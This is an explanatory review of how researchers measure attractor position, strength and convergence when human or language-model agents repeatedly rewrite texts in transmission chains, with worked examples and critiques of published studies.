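# Measuring attractor strength and convergence in text transmission chains

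## What is a text transmission chain, and what does it mean for one to have an attractor?

A text transmission chain is a sequence of agents, which can be people or language models, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text and an instruction, and passes on a new text. Psychologists have run such chains with people for about a century to study how stories change as they are passed on. Interest in chains of language models is more recent and comes from practical use, where one model may condense a news report, a second rewrite it and a third reformat it, and the reader sees only the last version. Small changes at each step can add up. If they make texts that started out very different end up alike, researchers say that the chain has an attractor.

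### From the telephone game to language models

Most people know the method as the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett turned it into an experiment and published the results in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a story, then wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same. Bartlett wanted to know how a rumour, a story or a decorative design reaches what he called, in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, a "thoroughly conventionalised form", the settled version that a group goes on repeating.

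Many of Bartlett's texts were folk tales from cultures remote from his participants' own. Passages quoted in Ost and Costall's *Misremembering Bartlett* show that he picked them partly because he expected them to change a great deal. He also tried a cricket report on keen followers of sport, who garbled it as well. Ost and Costall think his experiments never supported the claim, often made in textbooks, that memory is always unreliable. They draw attention to a part of his theory that textbooks tend to omit, which says that material that already fits what people know should survive fairly well and that the retold version eventually "approaches stability". This is close to the modern idea of an attractor.

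With language models, the whole design fits in one line:

textₜ₊₁ = model(instruction, textₜ)

Here text₀ is the source text given to the first agent, and each use of the formula is a step. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) took 20 human-written source texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments) and sent each through a 50-step chain five times. Each complete chain is a run. They repeated this for every combination of six models and three instructions, which makes 1,800 runs.

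To compare texts, the researchers computed four numbers for each one: toxicity, from 0 to 1; positivity, from −1 to 1; difficulty, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs; and length in characters. Any number computed from a text in this way is called a text property. A polite email, for example, has a toxicity near 0.

Bartlett's participants rewrote the story from memory, so forgetting can explain much of the change in the human chains. A language model has the whole previous text in its input while it writes, so all the change in the machine chains comes from rewriting rather than forgetting.

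*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, acknowledges that people usually learn from several others, not just from one person as in a single-line chain. It defends the single line as a deliberate simplification that lets an experimenter isolate one effect at a time.

### One message after 50 steps

Perez and colleagues print one source text alongside the outputs of three chains that began with it. The text is a furious message about Vietnam. Its writer says the recipient accused them of lying and ran away when shown the actual quotations. The recipient had also sneered at the writer's combat experience, and the writer quotes two of the sneers, one about call girls' perfume and one about rifle ammunition. The writer calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". All three chains used GPT-3.5, which is now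 an old model.

In the first chain, every step had the instruction to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning. After 50 steps, only two sentences remained, still recognisably a complaint about a false accusation, ignored evidence and disrespectful remarks about Vietnam. The quoted sneers were gone, and the name-calling had become a statement that the recipient's behaviour "shows a lack of empathy". One fact had also changed, since the writer originally insisted that the two people were not friends but now announced the end of their friendship.

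The instruction in the second chain was to create a new text inspired by the old one. The final text was a paragraph about the importance of genuine connections, full of references to empathy, vulnerability and gratitude, and it didn't mention Vietnam or the quarrel.

The third instruction was to continue the text. After fifty steps, the text had become a farewell to a dead friend, which praises the friend's "legacy of kindness and love" and tells them to rest easy. Some of this loss comes from the task itself, because each agent passed on only its own continuation, so the second agent never saw the veteran's message.

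An attractor is a value or region toward which chains from *different* source texts converge, so the evidence for one has to come from several starting points. One source text can't establish that GPT-3.5 turns every text into a message of sympathy. This message may have ended up there because it is about friendship, and a complaint about a parking fine might have gone somewhere else.

### Where the idea of an attractor comes from

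The term "attractor" comes from cultural attraction theory, which grew out of the work of the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, beginning with a lecture published as *Anthropology and Psychology* (Sperber, 1985). The theory holds that people rebuild ideas from what they heard and from what they already know and care about. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) contrasts this with the view that people copy ideas with occasional errors. If people do rebuild ideas, and many do so in similar ways, a story can change in a consistent direction without anyone intending it.

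To say that a chain has an attractor is to say that changes tend to go toward a certain point, whatever the causes. In a passage that Buskell quotes, Sperber describes an attractor as a statistical construct that "does not physically 'attract' anything". The causes remain to be found, and they don't have to be mental. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, stress that they include everything that biases the changes. For a chain of language models, that would mean the training, the wording of the instruction and the software settings. An attractor therefore belongs to that whole combination, and the phrase "GPT-3.5's attractor" is imprecise unless it comes with the instruction GPT-3.5 was given.

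What exactly counts as an attractor is less settled than the confident vocabulary implies. Buskell finds four different notions in the literature:

- a tendency of individuals to transform what they receive in a patterned way
- a tendency of versions to cluster around some point
- a tendency of a version to become more common
- a tendency of versions to settle at an equilibrium

A population can have different attractors under these two notions, as Buskell shows with a model of smoking by Nicolas Claidière and Sperber. Each newcomer picks an older smoker to learn from, then adopts a habit of between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day, with a learning bias toward 5 and toward 25. If newcomers pick their teachers at random, the population clusters around those two values. If they strongly prefer teachers who smoke 10 a day, the population clusters around 10, although the learning bias is unchanged.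 In that case, the attractors are still at 5 and 25 by the first notion, but by the second there is one at 10.

So anyone who wants to measure an attractor has to choose a definition first. Perez and colleagues chose the fourth. Their attractor is the theoretical equilibrium of the repeated process, which they estimate by regression from the scores of the first and last texts. The choice causes fewer problems in a single-file chain than in the smoking model, because no agent picks whom it learns from. It still matters, though, because Buskell points out that transformations can be jumpy, with each version very unlike the one before, and such a process may have a pattern without any clustering.

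### Position, strength, drift and diffusion

An experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) illustrates the remaining terms with numbers. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts had the same factual content but ranged from very hedged ("speculative", "tentative") to absurdly certain ("mathematical fact"). Each text went through 100 runs of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the source texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. The final texts scored about 4.4 on average, regardless of the source text's score.

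The attractor position is where the attractor lies on the scale, here about 4.4. Attractor strength is how much of the initial difference from the attractor disappears over a stated number of steps. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten averages shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60, so roughly seven eighths of the difference disappeared in 100 steps. The number of steps must be stated because a weak tendency can remove as much of the difference as a strong one if it has more steps to act.

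Drift is systematic movement in one direction, and diffusion is the random spread of runs. The hedged sweetener texts drifted upward, by between 0.51 and 1.78 points, and the assertive ones drifted down. A different study in the same paper illustrates diffusion better. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a single text that laid out three perspectives on data privacy, and had a language model rate each version from 1 to 5 on how far it read as an abstract framework instead of a set of views that people hold. Over 100 steps, the average rating drifted up from 1.33 to 3.29 and the runs spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.65 to 1.88.

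Every run holds the identical text at step 0, so the initial standard deviation of 0.65 must come from inconsistency in the judge. The final standard deviation of 1.88 is close to the largest possible for scores between 1 and 5 with an average of 3.29. Most runs must therefore have ended near one end of the scale or the other, with hardly any near the average.

A score captures one aspect of a text. To compare whole texts, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue" should have nearby embeddings despite their different wording. An attractor's position in an embedding space is a point in many dimensions, rather than a point on a line as it was for assertiveness.

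### Why two runs from one source text differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs from the same source text can therefore differ from the first token. After one step of the chain, the two runs have different texts as input, and they may continue to diverge.

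Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Many experimenters also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Perez and colleagues used temperature 0.8 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability, while Ghafouri and Ferrara used temperature 1.

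The extreme case is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, removing almost all randomness. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to have the small model Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase its own output, starting from "We begin with a prologue". It alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence. Once a fully deterministic chain repeats a text, it must repeat the same loop forever. With random sampling, the chains in their experiments produced many more distinct sentences over 50 steps.

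Geng and colleagues also call such loops "attractors". But a loop that contains its own source text is not evidence of convergence, because the text has hardly changed and a different sentence might well have ended in a different loop.

Temperature can affect the strength of attraction as well as the spread. When Perez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama3-8B, attraction became stronger under the "rephrase" and "take inspiration" instructions, but not under "continue". They tentatively suggest that a higher temperature loosens constraints, which matters only where the task imposes some. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studies translation chains, fits with this finding, as controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt both reduced distortion, though neither prevented it.

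### What the next text depends on

In all of these chains each step is a fresh call to the model. The agent at step 31 has the instruction and the text from step 30, and no access to steps 0 to 29 except through whatever they left in that text. Geng and colleagues express this as the Markov property. Writing sₜ for the text at step t:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Once the current text is known, the earlier ones don't help predict the next. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this set-up an "agentic loop". Chatbot conversations and other loops that keep their history need separate treatment, because the model rereads the earlier texts.

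This property makes calculation much easier. If the model, the instruction and the settings stay fixed, the same rule governs every step, and applying it n times gives the probabilities for the text n steps later. Once two runs reach the same text, the probabilities for their later texts are the same, even if their earlier texts differed. Each step is also an observation of the same rule, so a single run of 50 steps provides 50 observations. If the instruction or the model alternates from step to step, as in some of Geng and colleagues' experiments, the next text still depends only on the current one, but the rule varies with the step.

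The Markov property holds for whole texts but may not hold for a score computed from them. For example, a rental contract and a love poem can both have a toxicity of 0.01, but a model told to continue them may well produce texts with different toxicity scores. The next agent sees the whole text, including information that the score leaves out, and an earlier score in the same chain might recover some of that information. Calculations that treat a score as if it had the Markov property are therefore approximations, and their accuracy depends on what the score measures and on the texts.

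## How can convergence on an attractor be told apart from random wandering?

Measuring how far each text has moved from the source text can't distinguish convergence from random wandering, because that distance grows in almost any chain. It grows whether an attractor pulls the texts somewhere, the rewriting wanders at random, or each agent just leaves something out. In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50 and became less similar to the original, but deletion alone could explain the drop in similarity.

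To find an attractor, a researcher has to check whether texts that started far apart end up close together. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) describes chains of people that started from very different mathematical functions, some of them complex, and all ended with simple ones, mostly rising straight lines.

### Two spreads

The test begins with source texts that score very differently on some text property. The researcher puts each source text through many runs and measures two quantities at each step. The spread between sources is how far apart the source texts' scores are after averaging over each text's runs. The spread between runs is how widely the scores from a single source text's runs vary around their average.

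Statisticians have a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a probability distribution by running a random process until its starting point no longer matters. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, start groups of chains at shared points, let the chains in each group run independently, and split the variance in two. For text scores, the split is:

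variance of all scores = variance of the source averages + average variance among runs of one source

The first term falls to zero if the source text stops mattering. The second doesn't, because sampling keeps the runs apart.

Each average comes from a limited number of runs, so the averages would differ slightly even if the source text no longer had any effect. Margossian and colleagues show that the variance of the averages would then equal the variance between runs divided by the number of runs per source text. With 100 runs per source text and a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 by chance.

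### Four cases with small numbers

Suppose four source texts score 2, 4, 6 and 8. At every step, a coin toss raises or lowers the score by 0.1, which stands in for the randomness of sampling. Ignore the ends of the scale for now. The cases differ in what else happens at each step:

- In the random walk, nothing else happens.
- In the common shift, every score also drops by 0.01.
- With a single attractor, the score first moves 5 per cent of the way toward 5.
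- With two attractors, it first moves 5 per cent of the way toward 3 or 7, whichever is nearer.

The table gives the values that a very large number of runs would produce. The range between sources is the highest average minus the lowest, and it starts at 6 in every case.

| Case | Source averages after 100 steps | Range between sources after 100 steps | Standard deviation between runs, step 25 | Standard deviation between runs, step 100 |
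|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Common shift | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Single attractor | all about 5 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Two attractors | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In the random walk, the ups and downs cancel on average, so the source averages stay the same while the runs keep spreading out. The variance of the runs grows in proportion to the number of steps, so their standard deviation doubles each time the number of steps quadruples. The common shift affects both spreads exactly as the random walk does, and only the change in the overall average distinguishes the two. A chain in which every agent makes the text slightly more formal might show this kind of shift.

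With a single attractor, the averages converge and the spread between runs levels off. Each step shrinks the existing variance by 9.75 per cent and the coin toss adds 0.01, so the variance settles at about 0.10.

Two attractors are easier to miss. The range between sources shrinks from 6 to 4 and then stops, leaving the source texts in two clumps. A fifth source text with a score of 5 would start on the boundary between them. Half its runs would go to 3 and half to 7, so its average would stay at 5 even though no run ends there, and the standard deviation between its runs would be about 2. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) has a useful measure for this, the stochastic floor, which is how often two runs with identical inputs reach different end-states through random sampling alone. It would be one half for the fifth source text and zero for the other four.

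### Why a ratio is not enough

Combining the two spreads into one number, such as the share of the total variance that the source text accounts for, can hide the difference between convergence and a random walk. That share falls in a random walk too, because the runs keep spreading. After 2,500 steps of the random walk above, the source text would account for only a sixth of the variance, even though the averages hadn't moved.

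Random wandering can also make averages converge when the scale has ends. On a scale from 0 to 10, a random walk that bounces off both ends will eventually bring all the source averages to about 5. The runs themselves, however, will be scattered evenly over the whole scale, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A good case for a single attractor therefore needs both source averages that converge and runs that stay close together.

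Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use a ratio with a different flaw. They studied debates rather than transmission chains, to test whether each model's debates with itself settle in their own region or keep diffusing. Their score divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses. They interpret values above 1 as separation, and report scores from 1.50 to 4.08. However, the average squared distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the score can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Their repeat runs returned to similar regions, which is better evidence that the debates settle.

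Another shortcut is to fit both a random-walk model and a model with a pull to a few trajectories, and keep whichever fits better. Evolutionary biologists often do this with the traits of species. Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn (2016), in *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*, warn that the model with a pull is often chosen when it shouldn't be, especially with small data sets, and that very small data errors can cause this. A noisy scorer could cause the same mistake with text. If one text scores high by luck, the next will probably score lower, which looks like a pull even if there is none.

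### Ten levels of certainty

Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener experiment (Study 2) suits the two-spread test because it has 100 runs for each of ten source texts meant to differ only in certainty. The ten averages all ended near 4.4 on the assertiveness scale, and the variance among them fell by 98.5 per cent.

Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report the spread between runs directly, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The five texts with the lowest starting scores and the five with the highest were 3.06 points apart at the start and 0.25 points apart at the end. The paper also gives the final gap as 0.45 standard deviations, so the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.55. That is far too narrow for runs that had wandered all over the scale, so on this one property the chains look like the single-attractor case.

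The final scores still depended slightly on the starting text. The originally assertive texts finished at 4.54 on average and the originally hedged ones at 4.29. This difference is too large to be chance, because with 100 runs per text the averages should scatter by only about 0.055. An analysis of variance, which compares the spread of the averages with the spread expected by chance, gave a ratio of 18, where chance alone gives about 1. That implies the source text still accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance among the 1,000 final scores. Perhaps convergence was incomplete and the difference would have vanished in a longer chain, or perhaps the texts settle permanently at slightly different positions.

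One reason to suspect the latter is that the ten texts differ slightly in content. The second most hedged text includes the remark that "preferences might simply shift elsewhere", and the assertive ones have no equivalent. Ghafouri and Ferrara print the version of this text that one run produced after a final rewriting for human readers. In it, sweeteners may disappoint people who want to lose weight, because those people tend to eat more later in the day. A very assertive source text ended as a plain statement that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. The two endings give nearly opposite impressions of whether sweeteners work, so texts can converge in certainty without converging in meaning.

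### Movement from both sides

The hedged texts became more assertive and the assertive texts became less so, which is stronger evidence of an attractor than movement in one direction would have been. If all ten had become more assertive, the cause might have been a common shift or a one-way process, such as agents dropping hedges, which would make the hedged texts more assertive and leave the assertive ones unchanged. Neither can make some texts more assertive and others less so.

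Movement from both sides also helps locate the attractor. A text that started at 4.1 rose and one that started at 5.8 fell, so the attractor should lie between those values, as 4.4 does. This check isn't possible for toxicity, because in Perez and colleagues' chains it quickly gathered in a narrow peak around 0, the bottom of the scale, and no text could approach from below.

Even movement from both sides doesn't show what causes the convergence. Agents that delete both hedges and words like "undeniably" would push texts toward the middle from both ends, and this would still count as an attractor.

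Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chains penalise overconfidence more than excessive hedging, because the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average while the two most hedged gained 1.70. A simpler explanation may be that the assertive texts started further from the attractor. The highest source text started 2.8 points above it and the lowest 2.0 below, so a pull that removed the same share of each text's distance would produce a similar asymmetry.

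### Emotional posts

The evidence for convergence is weaker in Ghafouri and Ferrara's Study 5. For the first part, they wrote five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, ranging from a flat announcement to one that begins "I'M SHAKING". Each post went through 100 runs of 100 steps, and a language model rated the emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Source post | Average intensity at the start | Average intensity after 100 steps |
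|---|---|---|
| Very low intensity | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

The range fell by about 42 per cent, from 4.45 to 2.59, compared with 87.5 per cent for certainty. The source post still accounted for just under half of the variance in the final ratings. All five posts moved down, and the calmest had almost reached the bottom of the scale, so a general loss of emotion could explain much of the narrowing.

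Ghafouri and Ferrara nevertheless conclude that the posts converge on a common equilibrium of about 2. The calmest post is hard to reconcile with this, because it started close to that value, at 2.30, and moved away. They also point out that a single text containing five such posts ended at 2.03, not significantly different from the average of 2.24 for the separate chains. But the final values behind that average lie between 1.06 and 3.65, so the chains need not be converging on it.

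Another problem is that the high-intensity post ended below two posts that had started well below it. If only a text's intensity mattered, and each step removed the same share of its distance from an attractor, the posts' average intensities could never change order. Something else in the posts must have influenced how their intensity changed.

In both printed endings, a personal post had become a memo about a "user". The very intense post became a report that the user felt excitement and anxiety. The calm one became a memo about finding a home near a railway line, which the original never mentioned, and its March 15 leaving date became a start date. Deletion alone can't explain the new subject or the changed meaning of the date.

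The judge's ratings are noisy. When it rated the most intense post 20 times in a preliminary check, the average was 5.95 and the standard deviation was 2.11. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of this random error, so the falls of three points or more are probably real. The spread between runs is less reliable because some of it comes from the judge.

### One attractor or two?

The second part of Study 5 looks more like the case with two attractors. The five posts again announced the move to Seattle but expressed different emotions, and the judge rated each text from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). After 100 steps, the rating had risen only from 1.28 to 2.24 for the anger post and from 1.21 to 2.05 for the anxiety post. It had fallen from 7.00 to 6.81 for the joy post and from 7.00 to 6.75 for the hope post.

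The disgust post went from 1.01 to 4.09, apparently a neutral ending. However, the judge classified 61 per cent of its final texts as hope and 33 per cent as anxiety, so the average probably hides a split, like that of the fifth source text on the boundary. From the reported percentages, two runs of the disgust post would receive different emotion labels about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the anger post. (Elsewhere the paper gives the final rating for disgust as 4.93, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

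This still doesn't prove that there are two attractors. The negative posts' ratings were rising and the positive posts' ratings were falling, so a single, very weak attractor might eventually bring them together. Longer chains and source posts with intermediate ratings would help. If there are two attractors, the intermediate posts should move toward one group or the other.

Perez and colleagues also found a hint of two attractors. With the two Llama3 models, the distribution of positivity developed two peaks. That distribution pools all the source texts and runs, so it doesn't show whether different source texts went to different peaks or runs of the same text split between them. Separating the variation between source texts from the variation between runs of the same text would distinguish these cases.

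### How widely spread is widely enough?

The test can find an attractor only if some of the source texts lead to it. In the two-attractor example, a researcher who used only the source texts that scored 2 and 4 would see them meet at 3 and conclude that there was only one attractor. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) demonstrates the same failure in statistics, where a standard diagnostic wrongly indicates convergence because all the chains are exploring just one of several regions. Margossian and colleagues argue that this usually happens because there are too few distinct starting points.

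The ten certainty texts vary widely in certainty but share one topic. Their convergence is therefore evidence of an attractor near 4.4 only for texts about sweeteners and weight, under one instruction and with one model. Ghafouri and Ferrara call this a "default certainty", which suggests something more general, but it may be the typical certainty of Gemini's training texts about sweeteners. Chains might settle higher on whether smoking causes lung cancer and lower on whether horoscopes predict the future. A first check would need only one hedged and one assertive source text on each of those topics.

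## How are an attractor's position and strength calculated?

Perez and colleagues get both numbers from a straight line. They plot each run as a dot, with the source text's score on the horizontal axis and the final text's score on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the dots by linear regression:

final score = I + s × initial score

The slope, s, is the share of the score difference between two source texts that remains at the end of the chain. If s is 0.2, two texts that start 4 points apart end 0.8 points apart on average. The intercept, I, is the predicted final score for a text with an initial score of 0.

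### Where the line meets the diagonal

Suppose four source texts score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their runs end at 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6 on average. Every 2 extra points at the start add 0.4 at the end, so s is 0.2. Extending the line back to an initial score of 0 gives an I of 4.

The attractor position is the score that the chain leaves unchanged. Call it p. Putting p in place of both scores gives p = I + s × p, and therefore:

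p = I / (1 − s)

In the example, the attractor's position is 4 / 0.8 = 5. On the graph, this is where the fitted line crosses the diagonal, along which the final score equals the initial one. The attractor strength is 1 − s, here 0.8, so the chain removes 80 per cent of each text's distance from 5. The text that started at 8 was 3 points away and ended 0.6 points away.

Now imagine giving each final text to a second chain of the same length, then a third. Subtracting p = I + s × p from the equation of the line shows that every chain multiplies the distance from p by s:

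final score − p = s × (initial score − p)

After k chains, the score is therefore:

p + sᵏ × (initial score − p)

The text that started at 8 would go to 5.6, then 5.12, then 5.024. The distance shrinks toward zero whenever s is between −1 and 1 (|s| < 1). If s is exactly 1, the line is parallel to the diagonal or lies on it, so there is no single point to converge on. If s is above 1, texts move away from the crossing point. If s is between −1 and 0, texts still converge, but they switch sides of the crossing point at each step. In that case 1 − s is above 1, although Perez and colleagues describe strength as running from 0 to 1.

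Position and strength can vary separately, as three made-up lines show:

| Fitted line | Position | Strength | End of a text that starts at 2 | End of a text that starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0.2 × initial | 5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 + 0.8 × initial | 5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.6 + 0.2 × initial | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Extending the calculation from one chain to many assumes that a model's text with a score of 5.6 will change just as a human text with that score would. The second chain would start from a model's text, but people wrote all the source texts used to fit the line, so the regression can't test this assumption.

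### From a whole chain to one step

If each step leaves a fraction φ of the distance from the attractor, n steps leave φⁿ of it, so s = φⁿ and the strength is 1 − φⁿ. The strength therefore depends on the number of steps. With φ = 0.95, it is 0.40 over 10 steps and 0.92 over 50, even though each step has the same effect. The position doesn't depend on the number of steps, because a score that one step leaves unchanged is also unchanged after fifty.

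To compare chains of different lengths, a researcher can convert a positive slope to a per-step factor:

φ = s^(1/n)

The half-life, the number of steps it takes to halve the distance, is often easier to picture. It equals ln 0.5 / ln φ, which is 13.5 steps for φ = 0.95. A strength of 0.2 over 50 steps corresponds to a half-life of about 155 steps, and a strength of 0.8 to about 22.

When strength is close to 1, it is a poor guide to how fast texts approach the attractor. Strengths of 0.99 and 0.999 over 50 steps look almost identical, but the half-lives are 7.5 and 5 steps. A long chain is good for finding the position of a strong attractor, but a short one is better for measuring the speed of approach.

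A negative slope can't be converted this way when the number of steps is even, because a real number raised to an even power is never negative. A negative slope after 50 steps must therefore come from chance or from a process that doesn't shrink distances by a constant factor.

So far the formulas describe averages. Individual runs also need a random term:

x(t+1) = c + φ × x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the score at step t, c is a constant and the noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model. Its attractor position is c / (1 − φ). Each step multiplies the existing variance between runs by φ² and adds σ², so when φ is between −1 and 1 the variance settles at:

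σ² / (1 − φ²)

The earlier coin-toss example with a single attractor had φ = 0.95 and σ = 0.1, which gave a variance of about 0.10. Setting φ = 0.5 and σ = 0.28 gives about the same variance, but the half-life falls from 13.5 steps to one. So runs can end close together because there was little noise, even if the pull was weak.

### One rate or several?

All these conversions assume that φ is the same at every step. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's certainty experiment, the gap between the hedged and assertive halves fell from 3.06 to 0.25 points in 100 steps. If φ were constant, it would have to be about 0.975, which gives a half-life of 28 steps.

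But any two points fit some constant rate, so only the steps in between can show whether the rate was constant. If it was, the gap would be about 2.4 points after 10 steps, 1.9 after 20 and 0.9 after 50. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts every ten steps and plotted the averages, but they give numbers only for the start and the end. They describe the general pattern across their five studies as "rapid initial filtering followed by stabilization". That is hard to reconcile with a half-life of 28 steps, at which more than three quarters of the gap would remain after step 10. If the gap had shrunk to 0.25 within 20 steps and stayed there, the half-life up to that point would have been under 6 steps, and the last quarter of a point might never disappear.

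Their experiment on discrete emotions does include figures from early in the chain. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge still assigned the source post's emotion label.

| Source post | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Anger | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Joy | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Hope | 100 | 38 | 32 |
| Disgust | 100 | 16 | 4 |

A quick approach to a level of about 32 per cent, with a half-life of just under 3 steps, fits the figures for hope much better than a decline to zero at a constant rate. At a constant rate, a fall to 38 per cent in 10 steps would leave less than 0.01 per cent after 100. Someone who had only the first and last figures and assumed that hope would eventually vanish would have calculated a half-life of 61 steps.

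One score can also combine content that changes at different rates. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article, hedged phrases had a half-life of one step, while the place name survived in every run. A score that depends on both kinds of content will change quickly at first and slowly later.

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. It analyses an idealised rewriting process that rejects some of the proposed rewrites, and proves that repeated rewriting removes the influence of the starting distribution at an exponential rate. The rate depends on the process's second-largest eigenvalue, a number between 0 and 1 that acts like the factor by which the slowest-fading differences shrink at each step. The other eigenvalues play the same role for differences that fade at least as fast. All of these differences can contribute early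 in a chain, and the slowest-fading ones dominate only later. So even where the theorem applies exactly, a half-life calculated from the first few steps may be too short.

Fitting the line separately to steps 0–10, 10–20 and so on tests whether φ is constant. If it is, the slopes should agree apart from sampling error.

### What strengthens the pull

Perez and colleagues chose their 20 source texts to cover a range of scores: five scientific abstracts at evenly spaced levels of difficulty, five social media comments that differ in toxicity, five news articles that differ in positivity, and five more that differ in length. With five runs per text, each line is fitted to 100 points. There are 72 lines, one for each combination of six models, three instructions and four text properties.

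All 72 combinations had slopes between −1 and 1, so by Perez and colleagues' definition each has an attractor. This criterion is lenient, because a slope of 0.97 would meet it, as would a process that changes every text once and then leaves it alone. The differences in strength are more informative. To estimate them, they fitted a Bayesian model in which strength is the sum of the effects of the instruction, the language model and the text property. Given such a model and the data, a 95 per cent credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference.

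| Stronger attraction | Weaker attraction | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 to 0.35 |
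| GPT-3.5 | Llama3-70B | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | 0.03 to 0.31 |

These effects are large. If the per-step factor were constant, a rise in strength from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the half-life from 50 steps to about 22. But the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the Bayesian model treats each of the 72 strengths as exact and leaves out the error in each fitted line.

The instruction may have this effect because "continue" gives a model more freedom than "rephrase", or because it removes the source text from the chain after the first step. To separate these explanations, Perez and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a single task, to write a new text inspired by the old one, and varied how much it should change, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attraction for toxicity, positivity and difficulty, but not for length. They suggest that a model applies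 "radical changes" to content, so the instruction doesn't give it more freedom over length.

Toxicity's lead is harder to interpret because only the five comments were chosen to vary in toxicity, and the news articles and abstracts presumably started close to 0. The slope therefore depends on how a few rude comments changed, and any instruct model that tones them down will get a high strength.

The two models with the weakest attraction, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, don't differ clearly from each other. The larger Llama3 model had weaker attraction than the smaller one, which may be partly due to size, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

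Two robustness checks, both with Llama3-8B, support the general pattern. Using 100 source texts instead of 20 gave similar values in 23 of 24 cases, and so did five rewordings of each instruction.

### Where the attractors were

For positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, the instruction affected the attractor's position as well as its strength. The attractor for "take inspiration" was 0.11 to 0.47 higher than the one for "rephrase", and the one for "continue" was 0.09 to 0.45 higher. Llama3-8B's attractor was 0.20 to 0.70 lower than GPT-4o-mini's, and was also lower than those of GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The toxicity attractors were all so close to 0 that they differed by only a few thousandths between instructions and models.

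Perez and colleagues found no significant differences between models in position for difficulty or length, but this isn't good evidence that the models agree. A Bayesian model combines the data with a starting assumption about each effect, called a prior. The priors for the strengths were normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, which is wide for a number between 0 and 1 but would be extremely narrow for a length in characters. The published intervals for length are about 5.5 wide, almost exactly what these priors would produce with no data, so the priors seem to have determined the result. The paper's graphs show that GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

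Perez and colleagues also compared the Base and Instruct versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B. A base model is trained only to predict text, while the instruct version is then fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The instruct versions had a lower attractor for length and a higher one for difficulty. They also showed stronger attraction for toxicity and weaker attraction for difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people share a strong preference, as they do against toxicity, and weakens it where preferences vary.

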